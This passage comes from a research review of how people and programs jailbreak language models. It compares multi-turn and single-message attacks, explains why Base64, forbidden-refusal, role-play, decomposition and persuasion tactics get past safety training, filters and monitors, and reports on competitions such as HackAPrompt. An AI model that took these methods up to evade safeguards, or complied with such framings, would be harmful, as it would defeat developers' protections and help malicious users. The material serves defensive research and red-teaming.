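| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% | 52.2% | 25.2% |

X-Teaming leads Crescendo on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but falls behind when both have the same small budget. On GPT-5, X-Teaming still leads, but by 7 points instead of 32. So a good part of X-Teaming's success came from starting again many times. Crescendo hardly depends on the extra budget, which suggests that its conversations are more effective per message.

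Retries and good messages also work well together. When Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting and restarting, the combined attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. In another test, they ran Crescendo repeatedly on the same behavior with high randomness, and after enough runs it did about as well as X-Teaming with a new plan each time.

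Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence that conversational skill itself helps. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Replacing Crescendo's message generator with one from any of those three attacks lowered its success rate substantially. The generators differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues say only that reading the replies may be the reason. They didn't test any single-message attacks, so they can't compare a ten-message conversation with ten separate messages.

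Conversations are hard to grade because a model may refuse the last request after giving away useful parts of the answer. One attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% according to its own judge, but fell to 17.6% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%.

### The same words in one message

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether turns matter in the most direct way, by keeping the text of five successful Crescendo conversations against RR and removing the turns.

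They started by asking why RR fails. Its training takes harmful examples and pushes the model's internal states away from what they were before. If $h$ is the original model's state at some point in a harmful answer and $h'$ is the state of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h,h')\big)$$

which is zero once the two states are at right angles or further apart. But this applies only to the examples in the training set, and those are single requests with their answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the states for harmful examples from the states for harmless ones, and it was right 99.9% of the time on new single-turn examples. They then gave it the harmful final answers from the five conversations. The words of each answer stayed the same, and only the amount of conversation in front of them changed. With more turns included, the classifier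 marked fewer of the words as harmful. The sharpest fall usually came when they added the second-to-last turn.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then pasted the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the jailbreak generally still worked. RR therefore failed because of the text that came before the request, and whether that text arrived in one turn or several made almost no difference. They point out that this isn't a practical attack, since the attacker has to supply the model's replies. The easiest way to get those replies is to have the conversation first.

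In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the attacks without the model's replies. They took the 537 human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues had published and put only the user's messages into one prompt, as a bulleted list, a numbered list or code. They sent these prompts to four models and compared the results with those from sending the original messages one at a time. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

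| Model | Messages sent in turn | Each single-message format | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The middle column gives the fair comparison. Averaged over all models and formats, one message succeeded 78.5% of the time and the conversation 76.8%, which is practically the same. Ha and colleagues emphasize the last column, where one message beats the conversation on every model, but that column allows three tries against one. On Llama 3 70B, each format did worse than the conversation, and one message came out ahead only because of the extra tries. Those tries helped much less than the formula predicts. Three independent tries at these rates would succeed about 94% of the time, but the three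 formats carry the same words and tend to fail on the same requests.

On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations got the highest possible harmfulness score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the single messages, depending on the format. Llama Guard 3, a classifier safeguard, let through 66.1% of the conversations but 56.6% to 58.5% of the single messages, probably because a list puts all the suspicious parts next to each other.

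Ha and colleagues conclude that certain tactics depend on using several turns, but they have far too little evidence to support this. Their main example is telling the model to continue after it has refused. Of the 18 jailbreaks that used this tactic, ten scored high both over several turns and as a single message, and only one fell from a high score to zero when put into a single message.

This experiment has bigger limits as evidence about people. All 537 conversations had already succeeded, so somebody had found the right words while seeing the model's replies. Ha and colleagues also replayed the conversations as fixed scripts on models the red-teamers had never talked to, so nobody could react when a reply went wrong. The experiment shows that successful text can still work in a single turn, but not that people could have written it without using several.

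Two other experiments each compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of an automated attack. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to jailbreak an agent, once with a single message and once with up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the best success rate during training was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker had a larger token budget but didn't use the extra tokens, and both versions settled on messages of about 70 tokens. *Dagger Behind Smile* (2025) tested an attack that wraps a request in a story with a happy ending. The one-turn version succeeded about 52% of the time across six models. The two-turn version did better on every model except Llama 3 70B, where the two were about equal. The paper's explanation is that in the one-turn version the model has to write the scene and the harmful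 analysis in one reply and may run out of room.

### Dividing up the human lead

Nobody has replayed the human jailbreaks as single messages on the defenses they were written for, so the 43-point lead on RR can't be divided exactly among its causes. The content of the attack seems to account for most of it, since the human messages worked about equally well with and without turns, and inpainting broke RR without a conversation. Retries come next, adding 16 to 25 points for X-Teaming on the two GPT models and 31 on Llama 3 8B. The breaks between turns changed results by only a few points in most direct comparisons, and somewhat more when a filter screened the messages.

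This leaves out how attackers use turns to find content that works. An attacker who sees a partly compliant reply learns what to ask next, which is probably the most valuable thing a conversation provides. But they could learn the same thing from a series of separate chats.

Li and colleagues suggest limiting red-teamers to one turn as a future experiment. If that meant one message in total, it would take away the retries and the feedback along with the turns, and a large drop would prove little. A better experiment would give everyone the same number of messages, the same time and the same view of every reply, and assign people at random to one of these conditions:

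| Condition | What the target sees |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Everything so far |
| Fresh chats, pasting allowed | The newest message, which may include earlier messages and replies |
| Fresh chats, no pasting | The newest message, with no text copied from earlier ones |

The difference between the top two rows would measure the effect of the turns themselves, and the difference between the bottom two would measure the effect of the accumulated text. Backtracking would have to count as a message. The judge would have to read everything the attacker obtained, because otherwise a conversation that delivers an answer in pieces would be scored as a failure.

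Such an experiment would also need to be large. With 240 behaviors per condition and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on a difference is about 9 points, more than the 4-point difference that *David vs. Goliath* found. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 1,200 attempts per condition, or up to 600 hours of work at half an hour each.

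## Why do context, fiction, decomposition and reframing get past defenses?

When Ha and colleagues combined multi-message human jailbreaks into single messages, the jailbreaks worked about as well as before, so most of their effectiveness came from what people had written. The writers had put requests into stories, given reasons for asking, changed the vocabulary or broken a task into pieces. Some of these changes exploit gaps in safety training. Others work because a text often doesn't reveal why its sender wants the answer, and training on the text alone can't fix that.

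### Two ways that safety training can fail

Developers train a chat model to continue ordinary text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first, *competing objectives*, is that an attacker can set these aims against each other, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring an instruction or writing a very unlikely continuation. The second, *mismatched generalization*, is that the model learned its abilities from far more varied text than it learned refusal from, so it can handle inputs that its safety training never covered.

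One attack exploits competing objectives by telling the model to open its answer with a friendly phrase. The instruction is harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal would then be an odd way to continue. Another attack exploits mismatched generalization by writing the request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in Base64, but its safety training probably contained few requests in that form.

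Wei and colleagues tried these and other attacks on 32 requests, drawn mostly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and labeled the answers by hand. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the bare request) | 3% | 0% |
| Friendly opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Usual refusal phrases forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
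| These three together | 56% | 66% |
| These three, with further demands on style and format | 94% | 81% |
| Best role-play prompt from a public website | 75% | 0% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

On Claude, the three simple attacks succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 requests, so at most 17 between them. Combined, they succeeded on 21, so at least four requests fell only to the combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same idea, with the hypothesis that a model can resist several techniques one at a time and still fail when an attacker combines them. People combine techniques easily, but a program that tests them one by one will miss these cases.

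Claude's defense against role-play attacks was narrow. The model resisted every such attack, and Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, and some other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

To check their explanations, Wei and colleagues changed one detail of an attack at a time. GPT-4 complied with 8 of the 32 requests when they forbade the usual refusal phrases, and with none when they reversed the rules to encourage those phrases. This is good evidence that the instructions themselves caused the compliance. Replacing the friendly opening with a neutral greeting lowered the number of requests it complied with from 7 to 2, which could be luck with so few requests.

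These tests support the two explanations only indirectly, because they used old models whose training data nobody outside the companies could inspect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls these explanations a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers don't understand well why particular attacks succeed.

### Why larger models have the same problem

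Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from what training rewards, so more data and larger models won't remove them. They point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. That method maximizes roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ scores how much people would like answer $y$ to input $x$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and $z$ is ordinary text. The second term penalizes moving away from $\pi_0$, and the third rewards predicting ordinary text well. Only the score $r$ rewards the model for refusing.

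A simplified case shows how an attacker can use this. Leave out the third term and suppose that the model can only refuse or comply. The best $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{comply}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{comply}\mid x)}\cdot e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the extra score for refusing. Suppose that $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ is 10,000 and that $\pi_0$ complies with a plainly worded request 20 times as often as it refuses. After training, the model refuses 500 times for every time it complies. Now an attacker finds a framing that makes $\pi_0$ comply a million times as often as it refuses. The trained model complies 100 times for every refusal, although the score favors refusal as strongly as before. A developer can increase the reward for refusing, but the attacker can look for a stronger framing, and a model that refuses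 whatever the instructions are will also turn away harmless users.

Mismatched generalization can get worse as models improve. The Base64 requests succeeded only 3% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand them. The more capable GPT-4 could, and it complied with a third. Wei and colleagues expected later models to have more such gaps, and suggested that GPT-5 might follow a simple cipher that GPT-4 couldn't. The cipher that AutoRISE used against GPT-5.4 in 2026 fits that expectation.

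A small filter can't judge a message that it can't decode, so Wei and colleagues call for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that the safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

### The tactics that red-teamers used

The table describes the seven tactics in Li and colleagues' list. The last column applies Wei and colleagues' two explanations to them.

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Why it can work |
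|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks plainly | The model doesn't refuse reliably |
| Echoing | Has the model repeat or expand a harmful statement | Competing objectives |
| Hidden intention streamline | Builds up to the request through harmless-looking messages | Mostly mismatched generalization |
| Injection | Dictates words or instructions that the answer must follow | Competing objectives |
| Obfuscation | Hides the harmful part among symbols, synonyms or another language | Mismatched generalization |
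| Output format | Demands a particular format or style | Both |
| Request framing | Adds a story, a role, an emergency, an emotion or a good cause | Both |

("Injection" in this list does not mean prompt injection, since the user writes everything.) Request framing, the broadest category, includes fiction, hypothetical questions, appeals to authority, false premises and claimed educational purposes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* places educational and research framings under competing objectives, because they give the model more reason to help. But if the refused requests in the training data were mostly blunt, training would also fail to cover these framings, so the two explanations overlap here.

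Obfuscation, hidden intention streamline and direct requests worked on all four defenses, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of shared weaknesses. But their tally counts only successful jailbreaks, so a tactic can rank high just because people tried it often. It also allows only one label per jailbreak, even though many mixed several tactics. A direct request may also have come at the end of a conversation that made the model more likely to comply.

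Other tactics depended on the defense. According to the red-teamers' comments, circuit breakers (RR) reacted to particular terms, so people got further by describing a concept and giving it a new name. One person's main tactic against DERTA and CYGNET was to make the model answer as its own opposite, but this hardly ever worked on latent adversarial training (LAT). Several people got past LAT with fiction, which worked less well on CYGNET. These are impressions from the handful of people who chose to answer a survey. If they are right, a program that used only the opposite framing would have made LAT look far safer than CYGNET, even though people broke LAT slightly more often.

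Added prompts, by contrast, don't seem to change which kinds of attack work. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference when they compared the same model with and without one. Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO don't change the model's weights, so it isn't surprising that the same weaknesses remained.

### The same words from different people

A company's security trainer and a criminal may both ask for a sample phishing email. If they send the same text, a defense that sees only the text has to treat them alike. It can estimate how likely it is that the sender is malicious ($M$) and not legitimate ($L$):

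$$P(M\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(x\mid M)\,P(M)+P(x\mid L)\,P(L)}$$

Suppose that one sender in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious senders are 100 times as likely as others to send some blunt request. The chance that someone who sends it is malicious is then about 9%. But an attacker can reword the request until it looks exactly like what security trainers send. Malicious and legitimate senders are then equally likely to send that text, so the chance falls to 0.1%, the same as for any sender. Refusing the text would turn away 999 legitimate people for every malicious one.

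Whether that is worth doing depends on the stakes. If $H$ is the harm from helping a malicious person and $B$ is the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one, refusal is better when

$$P(M\mid x)\cdot H>\big(1-P(M\mid x)\big)\cdot B$$

At 0.1%, $H$ has to be more than 999 times $B$ to justify refusing. Detailed instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands easily meet that threshold, so a developer can refuse them to everyone. A sample phishing email probably doesn't, so the developer has to accept that some criminals will get one too.

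Fiction is usually a different problem, though it often looks like the same one. A novelist may honestly want a scene in which a chemist makes poison, but no story needs a recipe that works. A defense could allow the scene and withhold the recipe, which is just as dangerous inside a story as outside it. One of Nasr and colleagues' successful automated attacks on RPO used a request for a document written by a character in a spy thriller. If the model answers such a request with usable instructions, the defense has made a mistake that someone could have corrected by reading only the answer.

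Defenses that look at the answer can also make a model less useful. Some of the defended models in Li and colleagues' study produced gibberish around certain terms. One red-teamer complained that this could happen in reply to an ordinary question about what doctors do, as soon as the answer mentioned disease. Another thought all the defended models were too safe to be worth using.

Tests of prompt injection show the trade-off in numbers. One of the office-style injections that got past Nasr and colleagues' detectors was a note about a company rule that required deleting a file. Some offices might really have such a rule, and they conclude that a detector can't flag such notes without many more false alarms. The table averages their results over the four models they tested, and the last column gives the share of scenarios in which their search program succeeded.

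| Detector | User tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 93% |
| PromptGuard | 69% | 91% |
| Model Armor | 57% | 78% |
| PIGuard | 40% | 61% |
| Protect AI | 36% | 90% |

PromptGuard stopped almost no attacks, though it didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Model Armor and PIGuard prevented some attacks, but for each percentage point they cut from the attack success rate, the task completion rate fell by nearly one point. Protect AI reduced completed tasks by almost half and added very little protection. The benchmark counts unfinished tasks, not false alarms, but false alarms are the most likely cause of the losses because a detector does little except block text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that even this modest protection would remain if someone tuned the detectors to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

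A person who writes a believable message therefore has two advantages. The message differs from the attacks the detector was trained on, and it resembles the harmless text the detector must let through. More varied training data can remove only the first advantage.

### When no single part is harmful

*Decomposition* takes ambiguity further by splitting a harmful task into parts that each have innocent uses. Suppose that a filter gives each message $x_i$ a harm score $s(x_i)$ and blocks it above a threshold $\tau$, and that $h$ measures the harm that someone can do with a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$. Decomposition works when

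$$s(x_i)\le\tau\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad\text{while}\qquad h(a_1,\dots,a_k)>\tau$$

The filter can be right about every message and still fail to prevent the harm.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls an attacker of this kind an *inferential adversary*, who wants to learn something forbidden from a model's answers. A *security adversary* wants to force the model to write something forbidden. Security adversaries use jailbreaks. Crescendo is also an attack of this second type, because its innocent steps lead up to an answer that an output filter could still catch, which an inferential adversary never needs.

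The automated version of this attack uses a small model to answer a dangerous question with help from a larger model that has more knowledge. The small model writes several self-contained subquestions, sends them to the larger model and extracts the relevant parts of each reply. It can write further subquestions based on the replies, and then uses its collected notes to answer the original question.

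No single reply counts as a success in this attack, so Glukhov and colleagues measured how much closer the attacker came to the right answer. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. If $p_0$ is the probability that the small model gives to the correct option before the attack and $p_1$ the probability afterward, the leakage is

$$\mathrm{IIL}=p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

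The factor $p_1$ in front keeps the leakage small when the attacker is still mostly ignorant. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 1.98 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

The researchers chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flags as unsafe, and used the same classifier to screen all of the larger model's inputs and outputs. They compared decomposition with an adapted version of PAIR, which tried to get the whole question answered at once. An attack typically took six exchanges.

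| Attack | Small model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Decomposition | Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could be chance ($p=0.32$). It also set off the classifier much less often. With Llama 8B, the classifier flagged about one exchange in 200 on the biology questions. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because it had to get a forbidden question past the filter and a clear answer back, while each exchange in decomposition yielded a little information. The measure could overstate leakage, because working through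 a question in steps may itself help a small model answer better. Making a weapon also takes much more than answering test questions correctly.

### How much a defender has to give up

Glukhov and colleagues then asked what it would take to stop such an attacker. Suppose that a defense guarantees that no single answer leaks more than $\epsilon$ on average. They prove that $k$ answers then leak at most

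$$k\,\epsilon+(\text{a term for dependence between the answers})$$

and the second term is zero under some assumptions, for example if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. So if a developer wants to keep total leakage below 0.5 against someone who can ask 100 questions, this bound requires that each answer leak no more than 0.005.

Their example of a defense that gives this guarantee sends the real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise sends nothing useful, where $t$ is $\epsilon$ divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and that maximum is 0.5, then $t$ is 1%, and the model withholds 99 of every 100 answers to the questions that the defense covers, from honest users as well as attackers. The guarantee holds against every attacker in the class it covers, including those whose prior knowledge makes each answer as useful as possible,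 so a real defense could probably be much less strict. But answers that help many people will also help some attackers, and the theorems show that any defense with such a guarantee must make the model somewhat less useful to honest users.

An attacker can also split a harmful task across different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) paired weak models, which attempt harmful tasks but do them badly, with frontier models, which are capable but refuse. The weak model generates related harmless tasks, the frontier model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the real task. The frontier model's developer sees only the harmless tasks. On malicious hacking scripts and personalized manipulation, every weak model did best when combined with a frontier model, and did better than the frontier models alone.

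*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a similar division of labor, in which a weak model splits up the question and combines the answers, while a strong model supplies the missing knowledge. Compared with asking directly, decomposition helped attackers modestly on the cybersecurity questions and more on the biology questions.

A defender can monitor everything a user has asked, not just the newest message. Such a monitor can detect that five harmless questions add up to a dangerous one. It can also limit $k$, the number of answers one person gets. But an attacker can open several accounts or use several companies' models, so that each monitor sees only some of the questions.

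Innocent users also ask related questions, so monitoring whole accounts still produces false alarms. If a hypothetical service has a million users, 100 of them attackers, a monitor that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,090 accounts, of which 90 belong to attackers. Blocking them all would punish more than 100 innocent people for every attacker, so someone has to investigate, perhaps by asking users who they are and why they need the answers. That at least adds information missing from the questions themselves.

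Pure decomposition can't explain why humans outperform automated attacks on HarmBench, because an attack counts there only if the model produces the harmful content. But because of decomposition, a model whose defense stops every HarmBench attack, human and automated, could still help someone do harm.

### Can programs use these tactics too?

Wei and colleagues already had evidence in 2023 that models can carry out these tactics when instructed, so the tactics don't seem to need a special human talent. They asked GPT-4 to pick out the sensitive phrases in a request so that an attack could break them up. The resulting prompts succeeded on 34% of the 32 requests against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude v1.3. They also asked models to disguise requests in any way the model could still understand. That worked less often (22% and 12%, respectively), but Claude came up with Base64 on its own, and GPT-4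 found a way of writing Spanish with numbers in place of letters.

Decomposition needs even less ability. Glukhov and colleagues' attacker models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and learned the task from a few examples in the prompt.

A *persuasion attack* rewrites a harmful request as an appeal to, say, authority, emotion or a shared goal, much as a person might talk a colleague into bending a rule. Programs can write these appeals too. In *MixAT*, a program's persuasive paraphrases worked on most behaviors even against R2D2, and Hagendorff and colleagues' reasoning models used persuasion techniques from their instructions.

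In those experiments, people had named the tactic. Nasr and colleagues' search program got no such guidance. Against prompt sandwiching, which reminds the model of the user's task, one successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required. The reminder can't help much there, because it directs the model back to a task that now appears to include the attacker's. The program found this framing by trial and error, though people tend to credit such finds to human ingenuity.

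These tactics were mostly missing from the older programs, which either swapped tokens or relied on a weak attacking model. Li and colleagues published their list of tactics, most of the successful conversations, and the red-teamers' notes on their choices, partly so that others could train models to attack in the same way.

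## How do human jailbreakers search, iterate and reason?

A list of tactics doesn't show how people choose among them or what they do when one fails. Human attackers may succeed because they work out how a defense operates, in which case an automated attack that receives only scores will have trouble matching them. Another possible explanation is that many people try many things, and then a larger automated search should catch up. Interviews, a small survey and records of public competitions provide some evidence for both explanations, mostly about models from 2022 to 2024.

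### Interviews with early jailbreakers

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, report 28 interviews from December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. The sample included machine learning researchers, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

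Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from what people say instead of testing an existing one. They asked participants to attack a model on a shared screen and describe what they were doing. They then attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages from the interviews, grouped the labels, and stopped recruiting when new interviews hardly changed the groups. This method is good at identifying kinds of behavior, but it can't show how common each kind is or how often it works, so they mostly avoid giving counts.

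Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models in public, and some did it for a living. A single attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. One participant described spending an hour or two in a kind of trance of trial and error, on something he hadn't planned to try.

From the interviews, Inie and colleagues drew up 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques, in five groups.

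| Group | Strategies | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encodings, overriding instructions, changes of style | Writing the request as computer code |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion, leading questions | Asking for slightly more each time |
| Possible worlds | Imaginary machines, imaginary worlds | Having the model act as a computer on which anything works |
| Fiction | Changes of genre, redirected stories, role play | Asking for a poem or a forum post |
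| Stratagems | Scattershot, asking the model for help | Generating the same answer again, or starting a new chat |

Four of the groups are about what to write, and they overlap heavily with the tactics that Li and colleagues' red-teamers used. The stratagems are ways of searching. Regenerating an answer draws another sample, and opening a new chat restarts the search from a different point. One participant explained that once a model had put werewolves into a story, the only remedy was to undo every step back to before they appeared.

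Some of these techniques reached automated attacks much later. One participant asked a model how to get more paper clips, then a great many more, and so on up to turning the whole world into them. Russinovich and colleagues did not publish Crescendo, which uses similar small steps, until 2024.

Participants differed in how much they thought they understood. Several compared the work to magic or alchemy, and one said it felt like hacking at something with a machete. Another described it in terms of search algorithms, such as not getting stuck in local maxima. A third wrote instructions as if for a diligent person with a high school education, then worked backward from faults in the result to fix them. A fourth listed 10 or 20 approaches along one side of a spreadsheet and sensitive attributes such as race and age along the other, to try every combination. Rainbow Teaming fills in a similar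 grid automatically.

### What red-teamers noticed about each defense

Li and colleagues asked their red-teamers about each defense they had attacked, including which tactics worked and how the defense compared with the others. Answering was optional, and each question received only three to six comments. The table gives the main points.

| Defense | What people noticed | How they responded | Where they disagreed |
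|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Certain words produced gibberish, and the chat never recovered | Restarted, chose other words, moved slowly | Whether it was hard to beat |
| DERTA | It could become helpful again after refusing | Persisted and explained the request again | Whether fiction worked |
| CYGNET | It refused some harmless topics | Used logical appeals, odd text styles and fake scholarly articles | Whether plain requests worked |
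| LAT | It cut answers short, then kept refusing | Tried fiction, innocence or a different tone | Whether it was harder than ordinary Llama 3 |
| RMU | It avoided even subjects close to the forbidden one | Gave concepts new names | Little, since all three who answered found fiction weak |

The clearest case of someone investigating a defense comes from a red-teamer attacking RR. The red-teamer asked the model plain questions about what various things were and noted which words made it produce gibberish. They then started a new conversation and avoided those words. The questions couldn't have produced anything harmful, so their only use was to find out what the defense reacted to.

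That comment may instead be about RMU, the unlearning method that red-teamers attacked in the biology test. It uses viruses as its example, and an almost identical comment appears under RMU. Another respondent calls RR the virology model. Some respondents may have confused the two defenses, since both could produce gibberish. The account is still good evidence of how a person investigates a defense, but weaker evidence about RR.

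People also carried methods from one defense to the next. One red-teamer had a trick of making CYGNET answer as its own opposite. When this failed on LAT, they asked for a particular tone of voice instead, which worked very well. They hadn't thought of doing this while working on CYGNET and couldn't say whether it would have worked there. Another kept using one style of disguised text because it had worked before, and found that it made other tactics work on CYGNET as well.

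Some of the theories were shaky. One person thought LAT remembered messages they had deleted, so they separated their attempts by asking about sheep in New Zealand. They admitted they didn't know whether this made any difference. If the software did remove the deleted messages, the model could not have remembered them.

The red-teamers' comments only partly match Li and colleagues' measurements. One red-teamer said that successes on CYGNET took an extra 10 to 15 minutes, apparently compared with DERTA, but the averages for all red-teamers differ by only four minutes. Another said that RR usually wasn't very difficult to beat, though people broke it less often than any of the other three HarmBench defenses. Most complaints about difficulty were about LAT and CYGNET, where each success took longest. Perhaps people judged a defense more by how long each success took than by the attempts they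 had abandoned.

### What competitions show about numbers and copying

HackAPrompt, a public competition held in May and June 2023, produced far more data. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote some 600,000 prompts for $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten levels had a template with a task for the model, such as translating a sentence, and a gap for the participant's text. On nearly every level, the aim was to make the model output exactly "I have been PWNED". Shorter prompts earned more points. Participants solved nine of the levels within a few days, but nobody ever solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

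| Where people entered prompts | Prompts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice area | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Official submissions | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

While practicing, people failed about 12 times for every success. They then submitted mostly prompts they had already seen work, so the submissions alone make them look far more skillful than they were. Participants in the competition described in Dziemian and colleagues' 2026 report were similarly selective, asking for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts.

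Effort was certainly uneven across participants, although the practice data are anonymous and can't show exactly how the attempts were distributed. Participants sent an average of about 200 practice prompts each, but the second-place team reported sending 22,000 to one of the three models alone. Teams could have at most four members, so this was more than 27 times what four average participants would have sent.

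The three leading teams each described their methods. The winners relied on manual trial and error over several days and kept a record of failures and near misses. The third team also relied mainly on trial and error, but it followed a routine. It first got the target phrase to appear anywhere in the output, then made small changes to the prompt to see whether the phrase still appeared. If it did, the team removed the unwanted text and shortened the prompt; otherwise, they started again.

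The second team built its own testing software, with a searchable collection of old prompts and the replies to them. It ran every stored prompt on the other levels and found shorter solutions to two of them. Most of Inie and colleagues' participants had no organized records, though many thought they should. Three reports from winners can't prove that keeping records causes success, because other teams may have kept equally good records and lost.

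Competitors could work out each other's ideas without being told them. Points depended on prompt length, so the second team could calculate the length of its rivals' prompts from the public scores. When a rival submitted a solution of 4,042 tokens, one member noticed that this was close to ChatGPT's limit and concluded that the rival had filled the available space to leave the model no room to add unwanted text after the phrase. The team had its own version within a couple of hours.

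Outside competitions, people openly copied each other. One of Inie and colleagues' participants described a group of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who kept adapting each other's ideas, as in improvised theater. A member of a professional red team said their academic methods didn't suit chatbots, so they began building a new set of tools from what Twitter users were doing. Developers could read the same posts, and participants saw attacks stop working from week to week.

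Copied methods can also work on new targets. *Tensor Trust* (2023) describes an online game in which players tried to get past each other's defenses without seeing them or the secret access code. The game ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many of the players' attacks also worked on other models, and their strategies made it easier to attack real applications quite unlike the game. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a later competition to attack AI agents on Gray Swan's website, with cash prizes and live leaderboards. The leaderboards would have shown participants when somebody had found something better, as in HackAPrompt. In one successful attack, a user sent a medical assistant several messages to get it to disclose another patient's records.

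### What a person can learn from a refusal

People and programs go through the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, but they do each step differently.

People get ideas for attacks from what they have seen and done elsewhere, including reading other people's prompts and persuading someone in everyday life. They can also change an attack's whole framing in one step, as strategy-level programs do.

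Human attackers judge a reply by reading it, so they notice which word came just before the gibberish, whether the model misunderstood or objected, and whether an answer failed only because of a full stop at the end. An automated attack may receive only a pass or fail, or a grade from 1 to 10.

Programs have an advantage in selection because they can keep every candidate with its score, while most people rely on memory and scattered notes. But people can select for qualities that a simple score leaves out. The third HackAPrompt team, for example, checked whether a prompt was stable before continuing with it.

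Human jailbreakers differ most from automated attacks in how they respond to a failed message. A program that receives only a score for each message shifts its search toward messages that scored better. A person can treat the failure as a clue to its cause, which may rule out hundreds of untried messages.

Suppose a model has produced gibberish in reply to a request, and the attacker thinks there is an even chance that it reacted to one word or to the topic. Repeating the request would help little, because it would fail in both cases. A harmless question that contains the word is more useful. Say it produces gibberish 90% of the time if the word is the cause, and 10% of the time if the topic is. If the model produces gibberish again, the chance that the word is to blame rises to

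$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=90\%$$

and a second harmless question with the same result would raise it to almost 99%, if the two results are independent.

Information theory gives a way to compare this with blind guessing. An outcome that has probability $p$ and otherwise doesn't happen carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a pass-or-fail result carries about 0.011 bits, because the attacker already knew that it would almost certainly fail. The first harmless question gives $1-H(0.9)\approx 0.53$ bits about the cause of the gibberish, nearly 50 times as much.

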